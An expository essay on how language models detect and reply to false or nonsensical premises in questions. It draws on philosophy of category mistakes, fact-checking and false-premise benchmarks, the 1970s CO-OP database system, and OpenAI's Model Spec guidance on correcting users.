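A search can settle whether a recent premise is true, if the system runs one. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center repeated *Wired*'s question to ChatGPT two days after the raid. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the fault lay in how the system decides when to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and may therefore have given it fewer resources.

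That decision is especially difficult when a question has a surprising premise. A model might skip looking up a premise it already treats as false, even though checking matters most for the most surprising recent events.

Evidence doesn't always change the answer, as Earp's exchange shows. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how models weigh evidence against the answers they give without it. The researchers asked for a verdict on each claim ten times without evidence and counted a model as confident about the claim if all ten verdicts matched. On claims from fact-checking collections, accurate evidence corrected 67% of DeepSeek-V3's uncertain errors but only 41% of its confident ones.

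Sun and colleagues also collected 3,995 true claims about events newer than the models' training data. They found that models generally fill in missing facts and update outdated ones more readily than they correct confident errors. This suggests that search will usually help with recent events, but less so when the model starts with high confidence that nothing happened. The collection can't show how often models deny new events, because it includes only claims that the models got wrong when given no evidence.

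Making a model defer to whatever it reads would leave it open to false evidence. When Sun and colleagues gave models doctored evidence, DeepSeek-V3 abandoned 28% of the correct answers it had been confident about, and Llama 3 8B abandoned 70%. A model that deferred this easily might accept a web page describing a Security Council resolution of 1931.

A model can use its cutoff to decide which premises to search for. If a premise concerns the period after the cutoff, or includes a word like "current", the model should search before denying anything. If it can't search, it should say that its information may be out of date. Question (b) contains "current", and France could in principle have restored its monarchy since the cutoff, although a model can safely treat this as very unlikely. Questions (a) and (d) concern years long before any model's cutoff, and no later event could change the fact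 that there was no Security Council in 1931.

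## Checking whether the question fits the kind of thing

Question (c) fails because treaties don't boil. Philosophers call a sentence with this fault a *category mistake*, a term coined by Gilbert Ryle. Searching for the Treaty of Versailles would not reveal the fault, since the treaty exists, and the question contains no date or place that could be wrong.

In 1938, Ryle compared "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" with "Saturday is in bed". The second sounds odd as well as untrue, which Ryle took to show that days and people belong to different categories. His best-known example, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. The visitor expects one more building, but the university is the way these parts are organised. Ryle thought that philosophers who treat the mind as a separate thing alongside the body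 make the same mistake.

Hardly anyone would ask (c) sincerely, but Ryle's visitor is sincere, and a helpful reply explains what a university is.

Category mistakes are hard to define exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, by Ofra Magidor, points out that "Two is odd" gives the number two a property that only odd numbers can have, yet is merely false, not a category mistake. So if a category mistake means giving a thing a property that its kind cannot have, "even number" must not count as a kind. In practice, people recognise category mistakes by their resemblance to clear cases such as "The number two is blue".

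### Four accounts of what goes wrong

Answering (c) with "100 °C" amounts to claiming that the Treaty of Versailles boils at 100 °C. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such a claim, and their accounts suggest different replies.

Ryle held that category mistakes are meaningless, which was the standard view in the 1940s and 1950s. Russell had dealt with a paradox about sets similarly, by ruling that it makes no sense to call a set a member of itself. In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence.

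One objection to the view that category errors are meaningless is that "The thing I am thinking about boils at 100 °C" is an ordinary sentence if the speaker is thinking about water. A sentence doesn't lose its meaning from one occasion to the next, so it must still mean something if the speaker is thinking about the Treaty of Versailles. Reports of category errors are also a problem for this view. "A user said that the Treaty of Versailles boils at 100 °C" makes sense and could be true, which is hard to explain if the words after "said that" mean nothing.

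A second account accepts that the claim has a meaning but denies that it is true or false, much as Strawson did for claims about the present king of France. Timothy Williamson argued that this leads to a contradiction. He assumed that a claim is true exactly when things are as described, and false exactly when they are not. If the claim that the treaty boils at 100 °C isn't true, the treaty doesn't boil at 100 °C. But if the claim isn't false either, it is not the case that the treaty doesn't boil at 100 °C. Supporters can reject these assumptions, as some philosophers already do because of paradoxes such as "This sentence is false."

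Calling category mistakes false is simpler than calling them meaningless. In 1954, this view was so unpopular that Arthur Prior said its supporters had to count themselves among "the heretics". Another dissenter, W. V. Quine, dismissed the meaninglessness view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". But falsehood alone doesn't explain why category mistakes sound odd. "2 + 2 = 5" is obviously false without being odd in the same way. And if "The treaty boils at 100 °C" is false, then "The treaty doesn't boil at 100 °C" is true, yet the second sentence sounds just as odd.

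A presupposition would explain this, because presuppositions survive negation. Magidor (2013) argues in the book *Category Mistakes* that category mistakes are odd because a presupposition fails. "Is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, and "boils at 100 °C" that its subject has a boiling point. This also explains why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds less odd, since "if" can filter out a presupposition.

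Nicholas Asher proposed that these presuppositions concern a thing's general type, so that "is prime" presupposes that its subject is a number. Magidor's counterexample is a mathematician who says that polynomials can be prime too, and then calls a particular polynomial prime. This sounds fine, although a polynomial isn't a number. Magidor concludes that "is prime" instead presupposes that its subject is either prime or composite.

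A checker should look up whether the thing has the property in question, not just whether it is the right kind of thing. "What is the boiling point of table sugar?" passes a test for whether sugar is a substance, but sugar breaks down before it can boil. Only checking whether sugar has a boiling point would reveal the problem.

| Account | "The treaty boils at 100 °C" | "The treaty doesn't boil at 100 °C" | Reply to (c) |
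|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | Says nothing | Says nothing | The question makes no sense. |
| No truth value | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | No temperature is right or wrong. |
| Simply false | False | True | The treaty doesn't boil at any temperature. |
| Failed presupposition | False or neither, depending on the version | True or neither | The treaty has no boiling point, because it is an agreement between states. |

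A temperature is not a possible answer under any of the accounts. The last reply is the most useful because it identifies the false premise and explains why it is false. If Ryle's visitor were told only that the question makes no sense, the visitor would still think the university was a separate building.

A weakness of the presupposition account as a theory is that it doesn't explain why category mistakes seem distinctively odd, since it puts the boiling point of the Treaty of Versailles in the same class as the bald king of France. This grouping is convenient for a question-answering system, which can extract "The Treaty of Versailles has a boiling point" and check it like any other premise.

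### Why a rule about words doesn't work

A program might try to find category mistakes by looking up which words go together. Chomsky proposed rules of this kind in 1965, after changing his mind and deciding that category mistakes were ungrammatical. Nouns would carry features such as "animate" or "abstract", and verbs would specify the features they accept. "Admire" needs an animate subject, so "Sincerity admires the boy" would break a rule of grammar. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these rules would need features as specific as "grape" and "sock", because Hebrew has one verb used only for picking grapes and another used only for putting on socks.

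Even very detailed rules would fail, because words that clash in one sentence can fit together in another. "When did the negotiations over the Treaty of Versailles reach boiling point?" is a reasonable question. A historian might answer April 1919, when the Italian prime minister left the peace conference over a territorial dispute. Both this question and (c) contain "Treaty of Versailles" and "boiling point", but only (c) has a false premise.

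Speakers often cross categories deliberately when they use figurative language. A critic may call a poem pregnant, and a waiter may say that the ham sandwich left without paying, meaning the customer who ordered it. Listeners can often tell from the category clash that the meaning is figurative. A model that challenged every such clash would correct speakers who had made no mistake.

Technical fields also borrow everyday words. Physicists say quarks come in red, green and blue, but this "colour" is a kind of charge, unrelated to how quarks look. Language models have a "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. "What colours can quarks have?" and "What temperature should the model run at?" are both sound questions, but a checker that used only the everyday meanings would challenge the first and misinterpret the second.

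Some nouns can refer to more than one kind of thing. In "The book on the shelf is verbose", the shelf holds a physical copy, while "verbose" describes the text. A treaty is both an agreement and a document, so "How much does the Treaty of Versailles weigh?" could be a curator's question about a signed copy. (c) still fails on this reading, because paper chars instead of boiling. But a model following the rule that treaties have no physical properties would wrongly challenge the curator's question.

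Almost any apparent category error can make sense in the right context. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives "levitating a feather using the number five" as an example of something inconceivable, but notes that a reader could make sense of it if "the number five" were a particular hairdryer in a set. "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake only to people who assume that all priests are men.

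When the words in a question clash, the model should therefore look for another reading before challenging the premise. If a figurative or technical reading fits the conversation and has an ordinary answer, the model should normally give that answer. If the model would have to invent a reading, as with the hairdryer, it should say that the property doesn't apply.

### Noticing a mismatch

Hu and colleagues tested whether people distinguish impossible events from nonsensical ones. They wrote 70 phrases with alternative endings, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an air fryer, a freezer or a sigh, and asked 149 people to sort the results into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. People reliably distinguished impossible cases like the freezer from nonsensical ones like the sigh, although they rated both as having almost no chance of happening, so "nonsense" did not simply mean "even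 less likely". A language model's replies to the two cases should differ too. It should explain that a freezer is too cold to bake a cake, but that a sigh isn't a place where anyone could put one.

Language models also distinguish the nonsensical from the impossible to some extent. In five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the probabilities of the phrases separated the two categories. Hu and colleagues followed another model through its training and found that this distinction appeared before the one between impossible and improbable. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that models' internal activations also reflect people's judgements of how plausible an event is.

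However, related words can hide a mismatch. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared impossible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", with unlikely ones, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". Under certain conditions, every model they tested gave the impossible sentences higher probabilities, probably because brakes are more closely related to cars than explorers are. Treaties have little to do with boiling, so (c) is an easy case. "What rank did the Treaty of Versailles hold in the German army?" might be harder, because the treaty limited that army and texts often mention them together.

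Models can also reject coherent statements as nonsense. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to classify 85 statements based on 17 philosophical puzzles. The model correctly rejected 63 of the 68 incoherent or puzzling statements, but accepted only 7 of the 17 coherent ones. One coherent statement was "A square is drawn inside a circle", written as a counterpart to a statement about a figure that is both a square and a circle.

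A probe trained on the model's activations, recorded before it answered, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on coherent and incoherent statements) of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model's own answers. These results come from one small model, and most of the statements were contradictions or paradoxes, not category mistakes. At least one supposedly coherent statement, "The previous sentence is false", is also doubtful. When it appears alone, it has no previous sentence to refer to, so a model could reasonably object to it.

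### KG-FPQ: recognising a mismatch and acting on it

In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared false premises that involve the right kind of thing with ones that involve the wrong kind. They started from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "John Lennon, place of death, New York City". They then made the fact false by replacing the object with something from the same concept, such as Liverpool, which is also a city, or from a different one, such as the *Mona Lisa*. They also varied whether the substitute was a "neighbour" of the subject, meaning within five links of it in the graph, as Liverpool is to Lennon but the *Mona Lisa* is not.

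Zhu and colleagues turned each altered fact into a yes-or-no question, such as "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?", and a question that presupposes the false fact, such as "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" They used only facts whose true version the model had confirmed, to reduce errors caused by missing knowledge. They asked every question three times and took the majority result. A trained classifier graded the free-text answers and matched human labels 93% of the time.

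In the art domain, which covers works such as films and plays, average accuracy on yes/no questions was 0.70 for neighbours of the same concept and 0.83 for neighbours of a different concept. On the free-text test, it was 0.48 for both. The yes/no averages cover ten models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did not take the free-text test. The table uses only the eight models that took both tests.

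| Substitute in the art domain | Yes/no accuracy | Free-text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, same concept | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Neighbour, different concept | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Not a neighbour, same concept | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Not a neighbour, different concept | 0.86 | 0.55 |

When a question asked about a false fact directly, models rejected the fact much more easily if it involved the wrong kind of thing, such as a painting given as a place of death. This mismatch made almost no difference when the question presupposed the fact. A model could answer "no" to "Did John Lennon die in the *Mona Lisa*?" and still suggest a location when asked where in the painting he died. Some models showed a similar gap on Jung and Gonen's invented terms.

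The free-text averages are equal, but individual models differed. Qwen 1.5 7B improved from 0.50 to 0.59 when the neighbour belonged to a different concept. Llama 3 8B fell from 0.64 to 0.56, although its yes/no accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.90. The mismatch therefore made the false fact easier for Llama to reject when asked directly but harder to challenge in an open answer.

The overall gap between the two formats is less informative, because random guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right and almost none of the questions in the other format. Some models also favoured one answer. Llama 2 13B answered "no" so often that it scored below 0.5 on questions about true facts, which probably raised its score on the false ones. But a general preference for "no" can't easily explain why accuracy depends on the substitute.

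Replacing an entity with one from a different concept doesn't always produce a category error. Cities and sovereign states are separate concepts among the graph's 794, so replacing New York City with France would count as a change of concept, even though people can die in both. If the dataset contained only clear category errors, the yes/no accuracy might be even higher.

The models are from 2024 or earlier, but *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) finds the same gap on engineering problems.

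### BullshitBench: nonsense that sounds technical

Most models would probably catch (c), but they may miss nonsense that an expert could plausibly have written. Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* (2026) contains 100 nonsensical questions that use real professional vocabulary, with 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev used 13 techniques to write them, including inventing a plausible framework, applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong, and adding enough specific detail to make the question sound credible.

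Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each reply:

- Clear pushback (2 points): the reply plainly rejects the broken premise.
- Partial challenge (1 point): the reply points out problems but still works with the premise.
- Accepted nonsense (0 points): the reply treats the question as valid.

The final score is the average of the three grades.

One legal question concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of passages in a board resolution. Company directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act loyally and carefully in the company's interest, but a paragraph doesn't contain a measurable amount of these duties. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, but then defined it as how far a passage requires good faith, prudence and loyalty, and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the reply a score of 0.

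In early results from Arena, a company that publishes model rankings, the share of responses that clearly pushed back ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Qwen 3.5 was the best model from a developer other than Anthropic, at 78%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 13%. Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions such as DeepSeek. Letting a model reason first did not reliably help.

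By 7 May 2026, the leaderboard in Gostev's repository had grown to 156 combinations. The latest addition, the chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly rejected 34 nonsense questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. A ranking by clear rejections alone would put it well below GPT-5.4, even though it challenged most of the questions at least partly.

Every question in the benchmark is nonsense, so a high score can't show whether a model would also reject a sound question, such as one about the colour of quarks.

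#### Detection and style of reply

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique that shares the benchmark's title, argues that the scores mix whether a model notices the nonsense with whether it declines to work with it. The judging instructions give 0 to a reply that treats the terminology as a metaphor and then answers. Judges must also consider whether the answer outweighs the objection, which counts against models that write long replies. Claude models averaged about 1,500 characters per reply, compared with about 3,900 for models with no known connection to Claude.

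The reply about "fiduciary intensity" supports this criticism. It says the term isn't standard and then works with it anyway, which fits the benchmark's description of a partial challenge better than "accepted nonsense".

To find out how often this happened, Ashita Orbis searched 8,000 published replies for phrases such as "nonsensical" and "not a real concept". The phrases appeared in 194 of the 3,242 replies graded as accepting the nonsense, or 6%. Elsewhere the critique gives this rate as 4.5%, which doesn't match those counts. The true share could be well above 6%, because the search found the phrases in only 33% of replies that clearly pushed back and so misses most objections. But nobody read the matches to confirm that the models had noticed the problem.

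A broader search that included words such as "metaphor" and "analogy" matched 25% of the failed replies. This is much weaker evidence, because the added words were nearly twice as common in failed replies as in successful ones. A model that writes "I love this metaphor!" and then starts calculating may not have noticed anything wrong.

Giving credit for these replies would hardly change the ranking on the 0-to-2 scale. Giving one point to each of the 194 replies would raise OpenAI's average from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36. Giving one point to every match in the broader search would raise OpenAI's to 0.86 and Anthropic's to 1.38. The criticism is a good reason not to read the scores as pure detection rates, but it doesn't explain most of Anthropic's lead.

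Bias among the judges doesn't explain it either. The Claude judge graded Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did. The GPT judge favoured OpenAI's models by about a quarter of a point. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.796 when the order of the grades was taken into account. That is above the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions and just below the 0.8 standard for firm ones, so Ashita Orbis seems too harsh in describing the agreement as just too low for even tentative conclusions.

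There is also a good argument for scoring only what the user sees. If a model recognises that a medical concept is invented but still supplies a treatment plan based on it, the user may follow the plan. Ashita Orbis accepts that this makes the scoring defensible. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines replies that affirm a false statement while hinting at a problem, and describes models' responses to factual errors as ambiguous and ineffective.

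Gostev does not appear to have replied to the critique. The repository describes the benchmark as measuring whether models detect nonsense, call it out clearly and avoid continuing with it, which covers more than detection. But in May 2026 its main chart was still titled "Detection Rate by Model", the wording Ashita Orbis had objected to.

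## Choosing and wording the reply

A model that finds a false premise can correct the user, answer anyway, ask a question, or go along with the premise on purpose. Each of these suits some questions.

| Reply | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as asked | The premise is true, or any mistake in it makes no difference to the user. | Who was Prime Minister of Great Britain in 1725? |
| Answer and add a brief correction | The answer is the same without the false premise. | How did the League of Nations, which the United States joined in 1920, respond to the invasion of Manchuria? |
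| Correct the premise, then answer the nearest sound question | The question has no answer as it stands, but the user's aim is clear. | (a) What did the UN Security Council decide about Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931? |
| Ask what the user meant | The likely readings need different answers, or the model can't guess the user's aim. | (c) What is the boiling point of the Treaty of Versailles? |
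| Decline | The model can't confirm the premise and has nothing reliable to offer instead. | What did the Ostend Lighthouse Tribunal decide in 1908? |
| Play along | The user knows that the premise is untrue. | What would the Security Council have decided about Manchuria if it had existed in 1931? |

The United States never joined the League, but a user's mistake about this doesn't change how the League responded to the invasion. The model can describe the response and mention in half a sentence that the United States was not a member. It can't do this with (a), because without the Security Council there is no decision to describe.

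*The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, a 1989 project on question-answering systems, notes that helpful replies in real conversations typically combine an answer, a correction and a suggestion of something else to try.

### Replies to the four examples

A good reply to (a) might be:

> The UN Security Council didn't exist in 1931. It first met in January 1946. The League of Nations dealt with the invasion, and its Council agreed in December 1931 to send a commission of inquiry. In 1933 the League adopted the commission's report and declined to recognise Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria, and the Japanese delegation walked out.

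The correction comes first because the rest makes little sense without it. It includes a date the user can check and the name of the body to look up. The reply also keeps what the user had right, the invasion and the year. If the reply stopped after the second sentence, it would be accurate, but the user would have to ask again to learn what happened.

For (b), who the current monarch of France is, the user could want the present head of state or the end of the monarchy. Covering both is quicker than asking:

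> France has no monarch. It is a republic, and its head of state is the president. The last monarch was Napoleon III, who lost the throne in 1870.

Naming the president would be more useful still, provided the model can check that the name is up to date.

Question (c) has no obvious sound neighbour. The user may have mixed up two lines of a worksheet, or may be joking or testing the model:

> The Treaty of Versailles has no boiling point, because it is an agreement between states, not a substance. Were you looking for something else about the treaty?

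For (d), who was Prime Minister of Great Britain in 1700, "nobody" is true but could suggest that the post was vacant. The reply has to explain that there was no post:

> Nobody was prime minister, because neither the office nor the Kingdom of Great Britain existed yet. England and Scotland were separate kingdoms until 1707, and William III, who ruled both, chose and directed his own ministers. Later monarchs left more of daily government to their ministers, and one minister, usually the head of the Treasury, came to lead the rest. Historians generally count Robert Walpole, who took charge in 1721, as the first prime minister, although the title only became official in 1905.

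The first two sentences are enough for someone checking a quiz answer, but a student writing about the office needs the rest. Answering only "Robert Walpole" would be worse than either the short or the full reply, because it would put Walpole in power 21 years early.

### How CO-OP corrected database queries

Programmers faced the same problem when they first let people question databases in ordinary English. *An overview of cooperative answering in databases* (1998) traces the field to work at the University of Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. But a pilot version of one of its systems, CO-OP, was already running in 1978. That year, Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* explained how a true answer can mislead.

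Kaplan imagined someone asking a typical system which students failed the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The system returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed and is told no, then asks how many people passed and is told zero. The user learns that the course did not run that term only after asking whether it did. Every answer is true, but the first three leave the user believing that the course took place, which Kaplan called "stonewalling".

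The system could answer truthfully because the user's assumption was not strictly a presupposition. Kaplan defined a presupposition as something that every direct answer to a question implies. Naming any day in reply to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" implies that John has a weekly lesson. A *presumption* is something that all, or all but one, of the direct answers imply. In reply to "Did Sandy pass the prelims?", "yes" implies that Sandy took the exams, but "no" doesn't. Someone who knew that Sandy hadn't taken them would already know the answer and have no reason to ask, so asking the question shows that the person assumes Sandy took them.

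This argument also explains why "nothing" is a bad answer to (a). It is the only direct answer that doesn't imply that the Security Council existed. But nobody who knew that the Council didn't exist would ask what it decided. Kaplan argued that someone who notices such a mistake and doesn't correct it implicitly confirms it, even if their answer is true.

CO-OP turned each query into a set of things linked by relations. "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" became a chain of four items: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the whole query found nothing, the program ran the connected parts of the chain as separate queries. This query had nine such parts, so the program could check whether there were any students, any linguistics courses, any students with Fs, and so on. If the database contained no linguistics courses, the reply was "I don't know of any linguistics courses"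 instead of "None". When more than one part found nothing, the program reported the smallest, since that was the cause of the failure.

The parts came from the wording of the query, so the program needed no special knowledge of universities. Kaplan could move it to another database without changing how it found false assumptions. The word "Portable" in the title of the later journal article, *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (Kaplan, 1982), refers to this.

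Kaplan also reported a session with a real database, which the National Center for Atmospheric Research used to track its projects and their sponsors. The user, playing the head of a computer science department looking for research money, asked who sponsored active projects in mass storage. CO-OP replied, "I don't know of any projects in mass storage." Later the user asked what NASA Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods. This time CO-OP found no false assumption, so it replied that it knew of none and offered a list of everything NASA Headquarters did sponsor.

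CO-OP left one mistake uncorrected. The user asked for "the contact" at NASA Headquarters, but each project had its own, and the program listed them all. Four decades later, Kim and colleagues similarly suggested that if a question wrongly assumes there is only one of something, a system may do better to give every answer than to say the assumption is false.

A language model can't copy CO-OP's method directly. CO-OP looked for false assumptions only after a query returned nothing, so successful queries took no extra time. A language model has no empty result to trigger the check, because it can always produce a plausible decision for the Security Council. It has to check the premise before it answers, or while it is reasoning. CO-OP could also treat its database as a complete list of the centre's projects, but a model asked about an obscure tribunal usually has no complete list to consult.

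### Which replies people preferred

Kim and colleagues tested whether people want to hear about the failed premise. They chose 100 questions that they were confident had no answer because of one, and prepared four replies to each. For a question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, the replies were as follows:

- A bare statement that the question is unanswerable.
- An explanation that the system could not verify that anyone can buy the squirrel anywhere.
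- A statement that the question is unanswerable "because it grows to a length of 20 cm", followed by more about the animal's anatomy.
- The output of a 2020 system that searched all of Wikipedia, tidied up for grammar. For the squirrel, it was a sentence about the owner of a gnome who had decided not to sell it on eBay again.

Five raters, recruited through Google's internal crowdsourcing platform, compared every pair of replies to every question, for a total of 3,000 judgements. They could prefer either reply or call both good or both bad. They preferred the explanation of the failed premise to each of the other three replies, and the margin was especially clear against the bare statement.

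The reply about the squirrel's anatomy was a control for length. An explanation is always longer than "This question is unanswerable", and raters might like longer replies that stay on the subject. Kim and colleagues therefore put "This question is unanswerable because" in front of a random sentence from a related Wikipedia article. Raters preferred the real explanation to this reply too, so length and topic can't account for the whole result. But a squirrel's length is obviously no reason why nobody sells it, so the comparison doesn't show that naming the premise is better than giving other sensible explanations.

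The Wikipedia search in 2020 tested whether explanations would still be needed with a larger source of answers. They were, but current chatbots search far better, so the comparison now hardly applies to them.

The study supports pointing out the faulty premise rather than simply refusing to answer, but its evidence is limited. The preferences came from only five people, which is a narrow base however many judgements they made. Kim and colleagues measured only which reply people liked, not which one they trusted or learned from. They also included no questions with sound premises, so the raters never saw an explanation that wrongly called a true premise unverifiable. None of the four replies went on to answer a related question with a sound premise, as the replies to (a) and (d) above do.

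The explanations used "could not verify" or "it is unclear" because the system had checked only one Wikipedia page. The same wording in a reply to (a) would understate the information the model has. A user who read that the Council's existence in 1931 was "unclear" might keep looking for its decision.

### When to correct

A correction is worth making if leaving the mistake alone would probably do more harm. Four things matter: how likely the premise is to be false, how much harm it would do to endorse it, what a needless correction would cost, and whether the answer depends on the premise at all. A model could take them in this order:

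1. If the user knows that the premise is untrue, play along.
2. If an ordinary reading makes the premise true, answer on that reading, and mention the other reading if it is also likely.
3. Otherwise, estimate the probability that the premise is false and compare the costs of answering, expressing doubt and calling it false.
4. If a correction is worthwhile and the answer doesn't depend on the premise, give the answer and add the correction briefly. If the answer does depend on it, correct the premise first and then answer the nearest sound question, or ask what the user meant.

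The third step is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the premise is false. Suppose that endorsing a false premise or denying a true one does 10 units of harm, since either gives the user a false belief. Suppose also that any comment on the premise does 1 unit of harm by taking up the user's time and patience. Expressing doubt about a true premise adds 1 more unit, and expressing doubt about a false one reduces the 10 units of harm to 3.

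| Reply | Cost if the premise is true | Cost if it is false | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without comment | 0 | 10 | 10*p* |
| Say that the premise is doubtful | 2 | 4 | 2 + 2*p* |
| Say that the premise is false | 11 | 1 | 11 − 10*p* |

With these penalties, the model should answer without comment if *p* is below 25%, express doubt if it is between 25% and 75%, and call the premise false above that. The numbers are only illustrative, but there will be a middle range whenever expressing doubt does little harm and a flat denial is risky. The Ostend tribunal falls in this range, so the model should reply "I can find no record of it". It should then stop or turn to something it can support, since Jung and Gonen found false claims later in some of the abstentions they read.

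The thresholds depend on the stakes. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take and assumes it is safe with alcohol. If endorsing a false premise here does 100 units of harm, and expressing doubt still prevents 70% of that, the model should speak up once *p* reaches about 3%. But if endorsing the premise would do less harm than the 1 unit that any comment does, the model should say nothing even when it is certain the premise is false. For example, CO-OP's user lost nothing by believing that NASA Headquarters had a single contact.

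The rule can fail because the model may estimate *p* wrongly. For example, chatbots denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, and a model that trusted its own estimate would have made the same mistake while following the rule. A model should therefore lower its estimate for anything after its training cutoff, and for obscure subjects it would expect to know little about.

### What developers ask of their models

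OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told models to assume by default that users want to learn and find out the truth. Helping them could include "gently correcting factual inaccuracies". In the main example, a user begins, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" The approved reply acknowledges that some people believe this, gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user wants to know. The rejected reply apologises, refuses to endorse the claim and calls it a misconception. Both replies correct the user, so they differ mainly in tone. If the user simply insists that the Earth is flat, the model should reply, "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!"

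Two other rules in that version apply to false premises. One prohibited lying by omission, which OpenAI defined as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model would break this rule if it identified during its reasoning that the Council didn't exist in 1931 but described a decision anyway. A model that never identified the error would not be lying, but it would break a separate requirement to get its facts right. The other rule was that the facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrases an objective question. The models that contradicted fewer false claims when users sounded more certain did not meet this standard.

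OpenAI also ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking has no separate place for challenging a question's premise. If a challenge to (a) counts as "no answer", it ranks level with "I don't know", although it is much more useful.

The guidance has since changed twice in relevant ways. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises". On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version. One of its five central values is honesty and transparency, and another is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style advice, as Newsroom America's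 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases. The older flat-Earth example has the same limitation, because the shape of the Earth is not in doubt. A model needs guidance most when it is only 60% sure that the user is wrong.

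Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. An approach like Anthropic's would rely more on the model's judgement about when and how to correct someone.

Models can depart from their developers' published guidance. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its guidance that its models did not yet fully follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their own developers' guidance and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

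### Pedantry and presumption

People who dislike being told "Well, actually" complain that the correction is pedantic, because the mistake made no difference, or that it is presumptuous, because it treats loose wording or a typo as ignorance.

The complaint about pedantry is often justified. A model that objects to "the Byzantine Empire" in a question about 1100 wastes the user's time, and under the decision rule it should not object. But the mistake in (a) matters to most people who would ask the question. A student would repeat it in an essay, and anyone who searched for Security Council records from 1931 would find none. A one-sentence correction also takes less time to read than a longer one and is just as useful.

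A model usually can't tell whether someone who typed "UN Security Council" believes that it existed in 1931 or meant to type "League of Nations". If the correction is about the Council rather than the user, the model doesn't need to know. "The Security Council first met in 1946" works in both cases, and someone who made a slip loses only a few seconds. "You seem to be confusing two organisations" makes a claim about the user's mind that may be wrong.

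Silently replacing a false premise can be more presumptuous than correcting it. A model might decide that the user meant the League and describe the League's actions without mentioning the change. In a passage of the current Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" is "risking paternalism or worse". The passage is about people's intentions and choices in general, but it fits this case well. The user can reject the substitution only if the model mentions it, and they might want to if their real question was whether the UN later discussed Manchuria.

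The same reasoning helps a model decide when to ask instead of guessing. OpenAI's 2025 guidance was to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking. For a question about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York and invite the user to say if they meant another. For a question about the roster of the Giants, a name several sports teams share, it should ask which team, unless it already knows which one the user follows. If someone asks what "the Council" decided about Manchuria in 1931, the model can answer for the League of Nations Council and say that it assumed the user meant that one.

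Once the model has corrected a premise, it should not keep returning to the error. OpenAI did not want its models' interventions to become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". If the user replies to the correction of (a) with a question about Manchukuo, the model should just answer the question.

### Fictional and counterfactual frames

Some untrue premises need no correction because the user never offered them as facts. "Who shared rooms with Sherlock Holmes?" is a question about fictional stories, and the answer is Dr Watson. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec allows models to state falsehoods where a reasonable user would not expect the truth, such as in creative writing, role-play and counterfactual reasoning. In one of its examples, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model invents an unemployment rate of 2.3%.

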